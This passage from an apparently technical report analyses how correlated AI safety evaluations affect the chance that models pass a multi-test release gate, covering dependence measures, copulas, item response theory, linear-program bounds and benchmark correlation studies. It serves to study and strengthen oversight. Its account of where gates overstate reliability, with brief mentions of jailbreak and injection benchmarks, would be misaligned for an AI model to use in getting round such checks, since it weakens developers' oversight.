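| −2 | 79.9% | 6.8% |
| −1 | 91.0% | 32.1% |
| 0 | 96.7% | 66.9% |
| 1 | 99.0% | 89.0% |

The average over the whole bell curve is 62%, the figure Pollanen reports for acceptable candidates.

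In this form, the model needs a pass rate for each evaluation and a single ρ for all pairs. It cannot represent negative dependence, such as a pool in which every candidate passes exactly one of two tests. Pollanen also warns that a set of correlated tests generally cannot be treated as equivalent to the same smaller number of independent tests for both acceptable and unacceptable candidates. With 20 tests, each with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 30%, and a latent correlation of 0.3, 55.5% of acceptable candidates pass every test, about as many as would pass 11.5 independent tests, while 0.094% of unacceptable candidates do, about as many as would pass 5.8.

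### Three numbers for the same dependence

The latent correlation measures how closely the hidden scores are related, and the phi coefficient does the same for the verdicts. A third measure, the *odds ratio*, is the odds of passing evaluation B among candidates that passed A, divided by the odds of passing B among candidates that failed A. It equals 1 when the two results are independent.

The table below keeps the latent correlation at 0.5 and changes only the threshold, which is the same for both evaluations.

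| Pass rate of each evaluation | Pass both | Latent correlation | Phi coefficient | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33.3% | 0.5 | 0.33 | 4.0 |
| 95% | 91.2% | 0.5 | 0.20 | 7.8 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 0.5 | 0.12 | 16.8 |

As failures become rarer, phi falls and the odds ratio rises, although the link between the hidden scores stays the same. A reader comparing the first and last rows would conclude from phi that the evaluations had become less dependent, and from the odds ratio that they had become more dependent.

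Phi is also lower than the latent correlation in every row. *smartcor* (2026), which describes a tool for choosing correlation measures, explains that an ordinary correlation understates the latent one when scores are sorted into categories. The understatement is greater with fewer categories, and a verdict has only two, pass and fail.

The latent correlation estimated from a two-by-two table is also called the *tetrachoric* correlation. *Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) defines it as the value of ρ at which a bivariate normal distribution, cut at the two thresholds, reproduces the observed joint rate. The paper finds it an unnatural measure unless the two outcomes came from something close to a normal distribution. Safety scores near 100% may not be normally distributed. The definition also fails when a cell of the table is empty, for example if no candidate failed both evaluations.

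The odds ratio needs no assumption about hidden scores, and it is easier to compare across pools with different pass rates. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often two AI agents failed the same tasks, using one pair of different models from the same vendor and one pair of models from different vendors. The logarithm of the odds ratio was 4.88 for the same-vendor pair and 4.67 for the different-vendor pair, a difference that could be due to chance. Phi was 0.75 for the same-vendor pair and 0.82 for the other, which on its own would suggest that agents from different vendors fail together more. But one agent in the same-vendor pair failed much more often than its partner, and unequal failure rates limit how high phi can be.

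Phi is the most convenient measure for calculating the share that passes both evaluations. The latent correlation is more useful for predicting how that share changes if the threshold moves, provided the normal model holds. Readers can't do either calculation from a report that gives a "correlation" between evaluations without specifying which one.

### Several factors

One trait may not be enough to describe how candidates differ. With several traits θ₁, θ₂ and so on, the score becomes

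S = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + noise,

where each evaluation has its own *loadings*, the λ's, which measure how strongly each trait affects it. If the traits are uncorrelated, the latent correlation between two evaluations is the product of their loadings on the first trait, plus the product on the second, and so on. Loadings can be negative, so the model can represent evaluations that pull in opposite directions. The joint pass rate is again an average over candidates, but the integral now has as many dimensions as there are traits.

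The effect of adding an evaluation depends on which group it belongs to. If half of all candidates pass each evaluation and the latent correlation within a group is 0.5, a candidate passes k evaluations from that group only if its trait θ is larger than k independent draws from the same normal distribution. Each of these k + 1 values is equally likely to be the largest, so the joint pass rate is 1/(k + 1), or 25% for three evaluations and 20% for four. A fourth evaluation from the same group would therefore pass 80% of the candidates that passed the first three, while one based on an unrelated trait would pass only 50% of them. A model with one average correlation would give the same prediction for both.

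Results on real safety benchmarks seem to need more than one factor to explain them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared factor models of their ability estimates from eight benchmarks. The one-factor model fitted badly and explained 47% of the variance, while two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm".

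Extra factors need more data. Ten evaluations with three factors have 30 loadings, which a developer with 20 candidates could not estimate reliably.

### Copulas and dependence in the extremes

A *copula* is a function that combines separate distributions into a joint one. *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (Li, Liu and Li, 2025) uses copulas to estimate how likely a self-driving car is to suffer a hardware failure and a cyberattack together. Sklar's theorem shows that every joint distribution can be split into the distributions of its parts and a copula that links them. The copula describes all the dependence between the parts, so an analyst can choose it separately from each evaluation's pass rate.

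Suppose each evaluation produces a hidden danger score, and a candidate passes if the score is low enough. The joint pass rate is then the copula C evaluated at the pass rates, C(p₁, p₂, …, pₖ). The Gaussian one-factor model is one such copula. Three others have formulas short enough for a calculator, where θ is now a number that sets the strength of dependence:

Gumbel: exp(−[(−ln p₁)^θ + … + (−ln pₖ)^θ]^(1/θ))

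Clayton: (p₁^(−θ) + … + pₖ^(−θ) − k + 1)^(−1/θ)

Frank: −(1/θ) × ln(1 + (e^(−θp₁) − 1) × … × (e^(−θpₖ) − 1)/(e^(−θ) − 1)^(k−1))

The families differ in how strongly the most extreme scores tend to occur together, which statisticians call *tail dependence*. According to Li and colleagues, the Gumbel copula has it only at the upper end, which here means the most dangerous candidates. The Clayton copula has it only at the lower end, and the t copula, a relative of the Gaussian, has it at both. The Frank copula has no significant tail dependence, and a Gaussian copula with a correlation below 1 has none.

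Tail dependence changes predictions about rare failures. Suppose 5% of candidates fail each of two evaluations and phi is 0.1. A Gaussian copula with a latent correlation of 0.31 and a Gumbel copula can both fit these figures. In both models, 14.5% of the candidates that fail one evaluation also fail the other. If the developer relaxes both thresholds so that only 1% fail each evaluation, that share falls to 6% in the Gaussian model and 11% in the Gumbel model. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it is under 2% in the Gaussian model and still 10% in the Gumbel model. The original verdicts cannot be used to tell which model is right.

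The choice of family also affects the joint pass rate over many evaluations, even with the same thresholds. In every model below except the first, each of the ten evaluations has a pass rate of 95% and each pair has a phi of 0.1.

| Model | Joint pass rate over ten evaluations |
|---|---|
| Independence | 60% |
| Gumbel copula | 65% |
| Gaussian one-factor | 69% |
| Frank copula | 69% |
| Clayton copula | 70% |
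| Beta-binomial | 70% |

The Gumbel figure is lower because more of the shared failures fall on a few very dangerous candidates that each fail many evaluations. The remaining failures are spread across more candidates.

Li and colleagues prove that joint failures become more likely as the dependence parameter rises. They demonstrate their method with simulations, so their work gives no reason to prefer one family of models for AI evaluations. To choose between families, a developer would need many candidates that fail several evaluations, and such candidates are rare when pass rates are high.

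### Models fitted to individual answers

The models so far use one verdict per evaluation, although hundreds of answers may lie behind it. *Item response theory*, which educational testers developed for exams, uses the answers themselves. In its two-parameter form, a model with ability θ gives a satisfactory answer to item j with probability

1/(1 + e^(−aⱼ(θ − bⱼ))).

The difficulty bⱼ is the ability at which this probability is 50%. The discrimination aⱼ measures how sharply the probability rises around that point.

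The formula gives a candidate's chance of a satisfactory answer on each item. The number of satisfactory answers on an evaluation then follows the Poisson-binomial distribution, which gives the candidate's chance of reaching the threshold. Multiplying these chances across evaluations gives the candidate's probability of passing all of them, and the average of that probability over the population is the joint pass rate.

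Small differences in ability can greatly change the chance of passing an evaluation. Suppose an evaluation has 100 equally difficult items with a discrimination of 1, and a candidate must pass at least 90 of them. A candidate with a 92% chance of passing each item has an 82% chance of passing the evaluation. If its ability were lower by 0.45, its chance on each item would fall to 88% and its chance of passing the evaluation would fall to 33%.

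The method can predict the effect of an untried threshold, and candidates need not all answer the same items. It assumes that answers are independent once ability is known. An automated judge that wrongly marks one style of answer as unsafe would break this assumption. Items must also work the same way for every kind of candidate. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) describes a check for this, which groups models by estimated ability and identifies items that one developer's models pass more often than another's within the same group. Such a difference suggests that the item measures something besides the intended ability.

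Estimates of an item's discrimination can also be unreliable when few models are tested. Human exams often have thousands of test-takers, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had about 5,000 items and at most 192 models. If an item happens to separate the models perfectly, its estimated discrimination grows without limit. The researchers split the models into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half and re-estimated their discrimination in the other. The items kept only 28% of their discrimination on the benchmark AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. When the researchers added *priors*, assumptions about plausible values that pull extreme estimates back, the figures rose to 68% and 76%.

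A *hierarchical Bayesian* model estimates such priors from the data. It treats the items' difficulties and discriminations as draws from common distributions, so the estimates for an item with few answers also use information from the other items. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) fits such a model to students' answers. *Skewed Score* (2025) uses a related regression for AI evaluations, with separate terms for the language model, the item, the judge and the combination of judge and item. A developer could use the judge terms to estimate how much of the correlation between two evaluations comes from their shared judge. The paper illustrates this item-level analysis only with simulated scores.

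These models produce a range of plausible joint pass rates. Adding items to the evaluations makes the estimates for each candidate more precise but provides no information about untested candidates. If only 20 candidates took the evaluations, the spread of ability in the population is uncertain even when there are many items, and the joint pass rate depends on that spread.

### What pairwise data leave open

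A developer cannot tell from pairwise data which of these models is right. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed two pools that both have a pass rate of 0.6 on each test and a joint pass rate of 0.465 on each pair, but their pass rates across all the tests together are 0.392 and 0.330. The first pool follows the Gaussian one-factor model with a latent correlation of 0.64. The second has the lowest joint pass rate that the shared figures allow.

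Let p be the pass rate of each test, q the joint pass rate of each pair, and r the share of candidates that pass all three. The share that passes A and B but not C is q − r, as is the share that passes A and C but not B. Subtracting these two shares and r from p leaves p − 2q + r, the share that passes only A. This share cannot be negative, so r must be at least 2q − p, which is 2 × 0.465 − 0.6 = 0.330.

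A developer who fits the Gaussian model to either pool gets 0.392, which overstates the second pool's joint rate by 0.062.

### More data can make a wrong bound worse

A developer might try to allow for such errors by reporting a lower bound on the joint pass rate. One common method is the *bootstrap*, which draws many new samples from the data, fits the model to each one and takes a low percentile of the resulting estimates. A 95% lower bound should be at or below the true joint pass rate in 95% of studies. The actual percentage is its *coverage*.

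Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if the fitted model overstates the joint pass rate, the coverage of such a bound tends to zero as the sample grows. The bound equals the model's estimate minus an allowance for sampling error, and that allowance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The model's own error stays at 0.062 however many observations there are. Eventually the allowance is smaller than the error, and the whole interval lies above the truth. (If the model understated the joint rate, the lower bound would remain safe but would be needlessly low.)

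They tested this by drawing 200 samples of each size from each pool.

| Sample size | Coverage when the Gaussian model is correct | Coverage when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 95% | 36% |
| 500 | 96% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 94% | 1% |

The two pools have the same pass rates and pairwise overlaps, so checking those would not have revealed the problem, but checking the three-way overlap would have. The second pool is also a constructed worst case in which no candidate passes exactly one test, so the experiment shows that the failure is possible, but not how common it is in practice.

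The work is a preprint by independent researchers. They report that in an earlier version they mistakenly drew the data for this experiment from the Gaussian model itself, in which case the collapse cannot occur.

### A bound without a dependence model

Bhardwaj and colleagues propose a way to bound the joint pass rate without assuming any particular form of dependence between evaluations. With k evaluations there are 2ᵏ possible patterns of passes and failures, such as "pass, pass, fail" for three. The share of candidates with each pattern is unknown, but the shares cannot be negative, must add up to 1, and must reproduce the measured pass rates and overlaps. A computer finds the smallest and largest shares that could pass every evaluation under these conditions, which are the lower and upper limits on the joint pass rate. Each search is a *linear program*, a standard type of optimisation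 problem in which the objective and the constraints are all simple sums.

For the ten evaluations with pass rates of 95% and a phi of 0.1, the limits on the joint pass rate are 56.5% and 77.5%. At the lower limit, 0.7% of candidates fail all ten evaluations and 42.8% fail exactly one. At the upper limit, every candidate that fails any evaluation fails two or three. All the correlated models in the earlier table give joint pass rates between these limits, and those rates are much closer to each other than the limits are. Agreement between several fitted models is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

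Measured rates also have sampling error. The researchers replace each one with an exact confidence interval, wide enough that all the intervals contain their true values at once at least 95% of the time. The program searches every combination of rates inside the intervals. Its minimum is a 95% lower bound on the joint pass rate however the evaluations depend on each other, as long as the observations are independent. In the experiment with the two pools, this bound was at or below the true rate in all 1,600 samples.

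The method was applied to four AI agents that all ran the same model on 717 tasks. All four succeeded on 53.3% of the tasks.

| Data used | Range allowed by the measured rates | Lower bound after sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 success rates and 6 pairwise overlaps | 0.508 to 0.557 | 0.2455 |
| The same and 4 three-way overlaps | 0.527 to 0.534 | 0.4116 |

Adding the three-way overlaps raised the lower bound from 0.2455 to 0.4116 without any new tasks. Most of the remaining gap between the bound and the observed 0.533 is due to sampling error, because the method has to allow for errors in 14 measured rates at once.

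For a release gate, candidates would replace tasks and evaluations would replace agents, but few developers have 717 independent candidates. With a few dozen, the intervals would be so wide that the bound might be of little use. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of evaluations, from 256 pass/fail patterns for eight evaluations to more than a million for twenty.

### Observing the joint outcome directly

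In the four-agent study, every agent attempted every task, so the joint success rate can be measured directly instead of inferred from its parts. All four succeeded on 382 of the 717 tasks. An exact 95% lower bound on that proportion is about 0.50, compared with 0.41 from the linear program. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend this direct method whenever the complete outcome is available.

In *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, Jiang and Yang (2026) use a Bayesian method to decide whether to approve software that lands a simulated aircraft. A safe landing must meet six conditions on touchdown position, vertical speed, horizontal speed, pitch and the contact of each landing leg. These conditions depend on one another, because a single gust of wind can make a landing fail several of them. Jiang and Yang avoid modelling this dependence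 by recording only whether each landing met all six.

The calculation starts from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s safe landings and f unsafe ones, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + f. A controller passes if there is at least a 95% probability that its true success rate is 95% or more, and fails if that probability is 5% or less. Otherwise, it needs more landings, with a minimum of 30 and a maximum of 100.

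Of 12 controllers, the rule rejected nine, approved one and left two undecided. The approved controller landed safely 99 times out of 100, which gives a 96.5% probability that it meets the required 95% success rate. One of the undecided controllers had an observed success rate of about 96%, but the probability that its true rate met the requirement was only 57%. A rule based only on the observed rate would have approved it. Exact confidence bounds lead to the same decisions in these two cases, because the 95% lower bound is 95.3% for 99 safe landings out of 100 and 91.1% for 96.

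Jiang and Yang did not measure how often their rule approves controllers that fall short of the requirement. They also report that it approved the successful controller after 74 landings, which does not fit the rule as they describe it. With a uniform prior, the rule should approve a controller after 58 landings with no failures or 92 with one failure.

The same calculation works for a release gate. If 24 of 30 candidates pass every evaluation, the exact 95% interval for the joint pass rate is 61% to 92%, regardless of how the evaluations depend on one another. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) provides similar Bayesian formulas for language-model results, including scores with more than two levels. The direct method cannot predict the joint pass rate with another evaluation or a different threshold, so that prediction still requires a model or new data.

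It also requires the observations to be independent. With 100 safe landings out of 100, the uniform prior gives a 99.4% probability that the controller meets the 95% requirement. If every landing merely repeated the result of the first, the 100 landings would count as one, and the probability would be 9.8%. Checkpoints from one training sweep may have a milder form of this problem.

Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study how far such dependence can undermine a safety claim. In their model, a failure can change the probability that the next run also fails. The assessor specifies only a few beliefs, such as how confident they are that the software meets its design target, rather than a complete prior. Salako and Zhao calculate the lowest confidence in the software that is consistent with those beliefs and the test results. Assuming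 independence is sometimes harmless, but in some scenarios a record with no failures gives less confidence than one with a few. A long run of successes could come from reliable software or from unreliable software whose results tend to repeat, and a few isolated failures are evidence against the second explanation.

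## How strongly safety evaluations fail together

All of these models need a measure of dependence as an input. Researchers usually get one by testing many language models on several benchmarks (published tests with a fixed scoring method) and correlating the scores. Measured correlations between safety benchmarks range from about −0.8 to about 0.9, depending on what the benchmarks reward, how responses are scored and which language models are tested.

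### Three groups among eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues based their factor analysis of eight benchmarks on the 134 models that had a valid score for every item. The three factors divide the benchmarks like this:

| Factor | Benchmarks | What turned responses into scores |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Language models acting as judges |
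| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity measure and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | A search for set phrases |

OR-Bench-Hard is reversed because strict models tend to do badly on it. Within the other groups, abilities on AdvBench and Health-ORSC correlate at 0.58 and abilities on TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer at 0.52, both well below the 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The refusal factor is almost uncorrelated with the truthfulness factor (0.01) but correlates at 0.65 with contextual harm.

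A developer who required models to pass both HarmBench and SORRY-Bench could therefore expect many of the models that failed one to fail the other. If the developer replaced SORRY-Bench with TruthfulQA, the failures would probably overlap less, and fewer models would pass both.

The average correlation over all pairs of the eight benchmarks is 0.10, but several pairs are strongly correlated, some of them negatively. A developer who saw only the average might treat the evaluations as nearly independent. The one-factor and beta-binomial models, which use one correlation for every pair, would fit these benchmarks badly.

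The number of factors is less certain than the table suggests. Some statistical criteria favour two factors over three, and the researchers regard only "at least two" as a firm conclusion. The grouping may also partly reflect how the benchmarks were scored rather than the behaviour they test. Language models judged all four benchmarks in the first group, and phrase matching scored both benchmarks in the third, though with only eight benchmarks this could be a coincidence.

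### Shared labels and shared scoring methods

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of scoring method and subject on a much larger set of benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 on safety and 17 on capabilities such as reasoning. They labelled each benchmark with the concept it is meant to measure, such as refusal, bias or privacy. After dropping eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings, they calculated how similarly each remaining pair ranked the models.

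Capability benchmarks with the same label consistently agreed with each other, but safety benchmarks often didn't. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between benchmarks varied widely and were often close to zero or negative.

Desai and colleagues checked this result with individual answers. They predicted whether each answer would be correct, first using one ability shared by both benchmarks and then using a separate ability for each. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher prediction than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Using separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.012 for pairs of capability benchmarks with the same label and by 0.032 for pairs of safety benchmarks with the same label. The gain was 0.062 for a refusal benchmark paired with an over-refusal benchmark, which penalises refusing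 harmless requests.

A label such as "bias" can cover several different behaviours, so the researchers do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. The result still matters for an r-of-k gate, because such a gate is appropriate only if all its evaluations test the same requirement, and two evaluations labelled "bias" may test different ones.

To study the effect of scoring, Desai and colleagues used regression to predict the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a format. Sharing either one raised the predicted correlation, but sharing a format raised it twice as much (0.275 against 0.138). When the researchers classified formats only by whether a language model judged the answers, the effect of format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared. Benchmarks scored by a language model correlated more strongly with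 each other than benchmarks about the same concept did.

This does not prove that the judges caused the similarity. Benchmarks with a language-model judge also require free-form answers, while many of the others are multiple choice, and a model may behave differently in the two formats.

Evaluations that seem unrelated can also fail together because they all depend on general capability. In one question from BBQ, a bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may get this wrong because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly, and accuracy scores on BBQ correlate more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. A candidate that reasons poorly might therefore fail BBQ together with other evaluations that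 require reasoning.

A minor scoring rule can change how models compare. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) ran five benchmark suites on 26 small language models. Most of the suites scored a safe answer 1, a harmful answer 0 and an ambiguous answer (including gibberish and irrelevant replies) 0.5. When they averaged the same answers but treated the ambiguous ones differently, the models' ranking changed considerably. Any correlation calculated from those rankings could change too.

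### Evaluations of agents

An agent is a language model that takes actions with tools, such as sending email or searching files. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared four safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models. Three of the benchmarks had results for the same 18 models:

- R-Judge shows the model records of agents' actions and asks whether they were unsafe.
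- InjecAgent tests whether the model resists instructions that an attacker has hidden in the output of a tool.
- AgentHarm tests whether the model carries out harmful tasks with several steps.

Wang and colleagues report a median correlation of 0.22 between benchmarks, but this seems to be the median of the absolute values. In their published scores for the 18 models, the correlation is 0.39 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, 0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.22 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm, so the median with signs is 0.02. The signs must be kept when calculating the chance that a model passes every evaluation.

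The researchers also looked for a common factor behind the scores but found none stronger than random data would produce, so they make no claim about an underlying safety trait. With 18 models, this is only weak evidence that no such trait exists. Even if the models were unrelated to each other, a measured correlation of 0.02 would be compatible with true values from about −0.45 to 0.48.

At an earlier stage of the same project, the correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm across seven models was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. It vanished when the sample grew to 18. A sample of seven can be misleading. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5. The result from the larger sample is also unstable, ranging from −0.22 to 0.39 depending on which developer's models are left out.

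AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. This may help explain why Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, has the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models (0.89) and the worst R-Judge score (0.04). It may be too weak to finish the harmful tasks. If so, its pass on AgentHarm would be correct for that version but a poor guide to the safety of a more capable successor.

Two tests of similar behaviour agreed much more closely. Wang and colleagues also gave the models StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, using prompts designed to get past safety training. After an adjustment for general knowledge, scores on this test and on AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 across 19 models, with a wide interval of 0.17 to 0.97.

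### One dominant factor within a single benchmark

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe safety as primarily one-dimensional, meaning that models that refuse one type of harmful request generally refuse the others too. This seems to contradict the results above.

The main data come from MultiJail, a benchmark of 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages and 18 categories of harm. The researchers tested 61 configurations, most of which were the same 16 or so base models at different randomness settings, and collected ten answers to each prompt. In a factor analysis, each factor's eigenvalue measures how much of the variation that factor accounts for. The largest eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second largest, and the researchers required a ratio of 3 to treat the data as having one main factor.

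The results are compatible because models can behave consistently within one benchmark and still rank differently on another. MultiJail's items are also much alike, since every prompt asks for something harmful, every safe answer is some form of refusal, and the same judge scores them all. No item rewards a model for answering a harmless request or for telling the truth. The eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared vary much more. Even the five that reward refusing harmful requests are spread over all three factors, perhaps partly because their prompts and scoring methods differ.

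The ratio was only 3.31 on a second benchmark, XSafety, which Zhang and colleagues consider a borderline case. They collected only one answer per prompt, and their simulations show that this can hide a common factor. It is therefore unclear whether models vary in more ways on XSafety or the data are just noisier.

The effect on a gate depends on how the assessor divides the questions. If each of MultiJail's 18 categories became a separate evaluation, the results would probably be strongly correlated, and the chance of passing all 18 would be well above the product of the individual pass rates. Dividing the questions by language might make the results less correlated. GPT models often had their highest failure rates in Swahili or Javanese, while Grok models had theirs in English, so the two families could fail different evaluations.

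### Two copies of one model

Two tests in the benchmark studies may agree because they measure similar behaviour or because they share a component, such as a judge. Correlation alone cannot separate these causes. Bhardwaj and colleagues changed one component and kept the rest the same in a preregistered experiment, meaning they recorded their hypotheses and methods before collecting the main data.

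In one experiment, pairs of AI agents worked on retail and financial tasks, called missions, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a limit. The first agent did its part, then passed the work to the second. Ordinary program code checked each agent's work, so errors by a judge model could not create a correlation between the agents' failures. The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B. The second ran the same model, a smaller model from the same company, or a model from another company, with 6,000 missions in each condition.

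When both agents ran the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the missions on which at least one failed. The correlation between their failures (phi coefficient) was 0.916. If each agent failed about 39% of its missions, as the researchers' figures suggest, and the failures had been independent, both would have failed on only 24% of the missions with at least one failure.

Using a different model for the second agent lowered the association significantly. The odds ratio was about 780 for two copies of one model, compared with about 130 for the same-vendor pairs discussed earlier and about 107 for the different-vendor pairs. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. Both are still very high, so sharing a model explains only part of the association. Some missions are probably hard for any model, and the second agent may also inherit mistakes from the first.

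These figures describe two fixed agents over thousands of missions. A gate calculation requires the results of a fixed set of evaluations over many candidates. The phi of 0.916 between the agents therefore does not estimate the phi between, for example, a fraud evaluation and a privacy evaluation.

The experiment is more relevant to evaluations that share a judge model. The shared judge corresponds to the repeated component in the experiment, since it may make the same mistake in every evaluation it scores. The experiment suggests that judging some evaluations with a different model would reduce this risk, and that it may not matter whether that model comes from another company. Both are guesses, because the agents in the experiment did tasks and did not judge answers.

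Changing the judge sometimes appears to make little difference. When Wang and colleagues rescored two of their additional tests with another judge, the models' scores correlated with the original ones at 0.97 and 0.98. For refusals on AgentHarm, however, agreement with a second judge was only 0.69. A developer can run the same check by having a second judge score the stored answers, without running the candidates again, but the check will miss any mistakes that both judges make.

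### From scores to verdicts

The four benchmark studies report correlations and factors, but calculating the chance of release requires knowing how often candidates pass every evaluation. Wang and colleagues published the scores of all 18 models, so anyone can choose a threshold and count the models that pass all three benchmarks. The table below uses arbitrary thresholds, each applied to all three. The R-Judge score is the share of harmless records that the model correctly called harmless.

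| | R-Judge and InjecAgent | R-Judge and AgentHarm | InjecAgent and AgentHarm | Models expected to pass all three if independent | Models that pass all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of scores | 0.39 | 0.02 | −0.22 | | |
| Phi at a threshold of 0.45 | 0.68 | −0.09 | 0.19 | 7.3 | 9 |
| Phi at a threshold of 0.55 | 0.56 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 5.6 | 7 |
| Phi at a threshold of 0.70 | 0.31 | −0.16 | −0.35 | 1.9 | 2 |

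The scores are the same in every row, but the correlation between verdicts (phi) changes with the threshold, and for InjecAgent and AgentHarm it changes sign. A lenient threshold separates only the worst models from the rest, and a strict one separates only the best, so each phi reflects a different part of the ranking. The correlation between scores summarises the whole ranking, so it cannot show how strongly the verdicts correlate at a particular threshold.

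At the two lower thresholds, slightly more models pass every evaluation than the product rule predicts. With 18 models, a difference of one or two could easily be due to chance.

How invalid answers are scored also affects these counts. Llama 3.1 8B gave a valid answer to only 116 of the 300 InjecAgent items. It scores 0.32 if the invalid answers are left out and 0.74 if they count as safe, so it passes a threshold of 0.70 only if they count as safe.

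Correlation has less effect on the share of models that pass both of two evaluations when pass rates are high. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution and that half of all models pass each evaluation. With a correlation of 0.89, like that between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, 42% of models pass both. With a correlation of −0.7, like that between either of those benchmarks and OR-Bench-Hard, only 13% do. If 95% of models pass each evaluation instead, 93.1% pass both at the first correlation and 90.0% at the second. With more evaluations, an error in the correlation can have a much larger effect.

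### Mixed pools and groups of similar candidates

All four studies used very varied sets of models. Desai and colleagues tested open models with 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested models ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to systems released in 2026. One developer's candidates for its next release are likely to be much more alike.

Retention, the share of acceptable candidates that pass every evaluation, depends on the correlation between evaluation results among acceptable candidates only, while the chance that an unacceptable candidate passes depends on the correlation among unacceptable ones. A correlation measured over a mixed pool also reflects the difference between the two groups.

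Suppose half of a pool is acceptable and half is not, and that within each group the scores on different evaluations are unrelated. If the average scores of the groups differ by d standard deviations on every evaluation, any two evaluations have a correlation of

d²/(4 + d²)

over the whole pool. With d = 1.63, this is 0.4, although the correlation within each group is zero.

False alarms among acceptable candidates are independent in this example, so if each of 12 evaluations fails 5% of acceptable candidates, 54% of them pass all 12. Using the mixed correlation of 0.4 in the earlier calculation would wrongly give 69%. It would also overstate how many unacceptable candidates pass the gate.

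The correlation within a group can also be higher than in the mixed pool. For example, the evaluations might share a judge that marks one style of answer as unsafe, and the acceptable candidates might differ mainly in whether they use that style. False alarms would then be strongly correlated among acceptable candidates, even if the correlation in the mixed pool was modest. A published correlation therefore can't safely be used as an upper or lower limit on the correlation within either group.

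### Noise in the scores

Random error usually makes two evaluations look less related than the properties they measure. If the errors in two scores are independent, the expected correlation is

correlation of the true values × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂),

where the reliability of a score is the share of its variation that is not random error. If two true values correlate at 0.8 and each score has a reliability of 0.7, the expected correlation between the scores is 0.56.

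Zhang and colleagues show a strong version of this effect with simulated answers that all depend on one known trait. The main component explained only 24% of the variation with one answer per prompt, 73% with ten, and over 85% with thirty. A researcher who saw only one answer per prompt might have concluded that the models differed in many unrelated ways.

The effect is smaller for scores based on hundreds of items, because much of the error averages out. Wang and colleagues estimated reliability by measuring how closely scores from two halves of a benchmark's items agreed. Their estimates were 0.96 to 0.99 for the three benchmarks in the table, so such errors would reduce a correlation by less than 3%. Noise from the choice of items therefore cannot explain why the benchmarks disagree. The estimates don't include differences between repeated runs, because each model was run on each benchmark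 only once.

A developer should correct a correlation for noise when checking whether two evaluations measure the same property, but not when predicting how many candidates will pass both. The joint pass rate depends on the correlation between the actual verdicts, including their noise, so a corrected correlation would exaggerate the rate. A measured correlation is right for this prediction only if the gate uses the same number of items and answers per item as the study did.

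Errors that a shared judge repeats in both evaluations can have the opposite effect and raise the correlation.

### The data a gate calculation needs

To calculate the joint pass rate, a developer needs a table with one row per candidate and one column per evaluation, recording whether each candidate passed at the thresholds the gate will use. The candidates should come from the same population the gate will screen. Every candidate has to take every evaluation, even after failing one, because otherwise the table cannot show which evaluations fail together.

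To calculate retention and the risk of clearing an unacceptable candidate, the developer also needs to know which candidates were truly acceptable. That judgement has to come from evidence other than the evaluations themselves, such as long tests by expert attackers or a record of incidents after release. If the developer called candidates acceptable because they had passed the same evaluations, it could not detect false alarms, in which an acceptable candidate fails an evaluation.

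Such data are slow to collect because joint errors are rare. Suppose two evaluations each fail 5% of acceptable candidates. If the false alarms are independent, 0.25% of acceptable candidates fail both evaluations, and if phi is 0.2, 1.2% do. A sample of 100 acceptable candidates is too small to tell these cases apart, because even with a phi of 0.2 there is a 30% chance that none of them fails both.

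Misses are usually more common than false alarms. If two evaluations each miss 30% of unacceptable candidates, 9% of those candidates will pass both when the misses are independent, and 13% when the correlation between misses (phi) is 0.2. A developer could create more unacceptable candidates to test by deliberately training models with known flaws, but these flaws might be easier or harder to detect than ones that arise by accident.

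Desai and colleagues released the answers and scores of their 53 models, so a developer could choose thresholds for a set of benchmarks and calculate the joint pass rate, the share of that mixed set of models that passes every benchmark. Measuring retention (the share of acceptable models that pass) or the share of unacceptable models that pass would also require a separate judgement of which models are acceptable.

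## Setting the threshold and sample size of each evaluation

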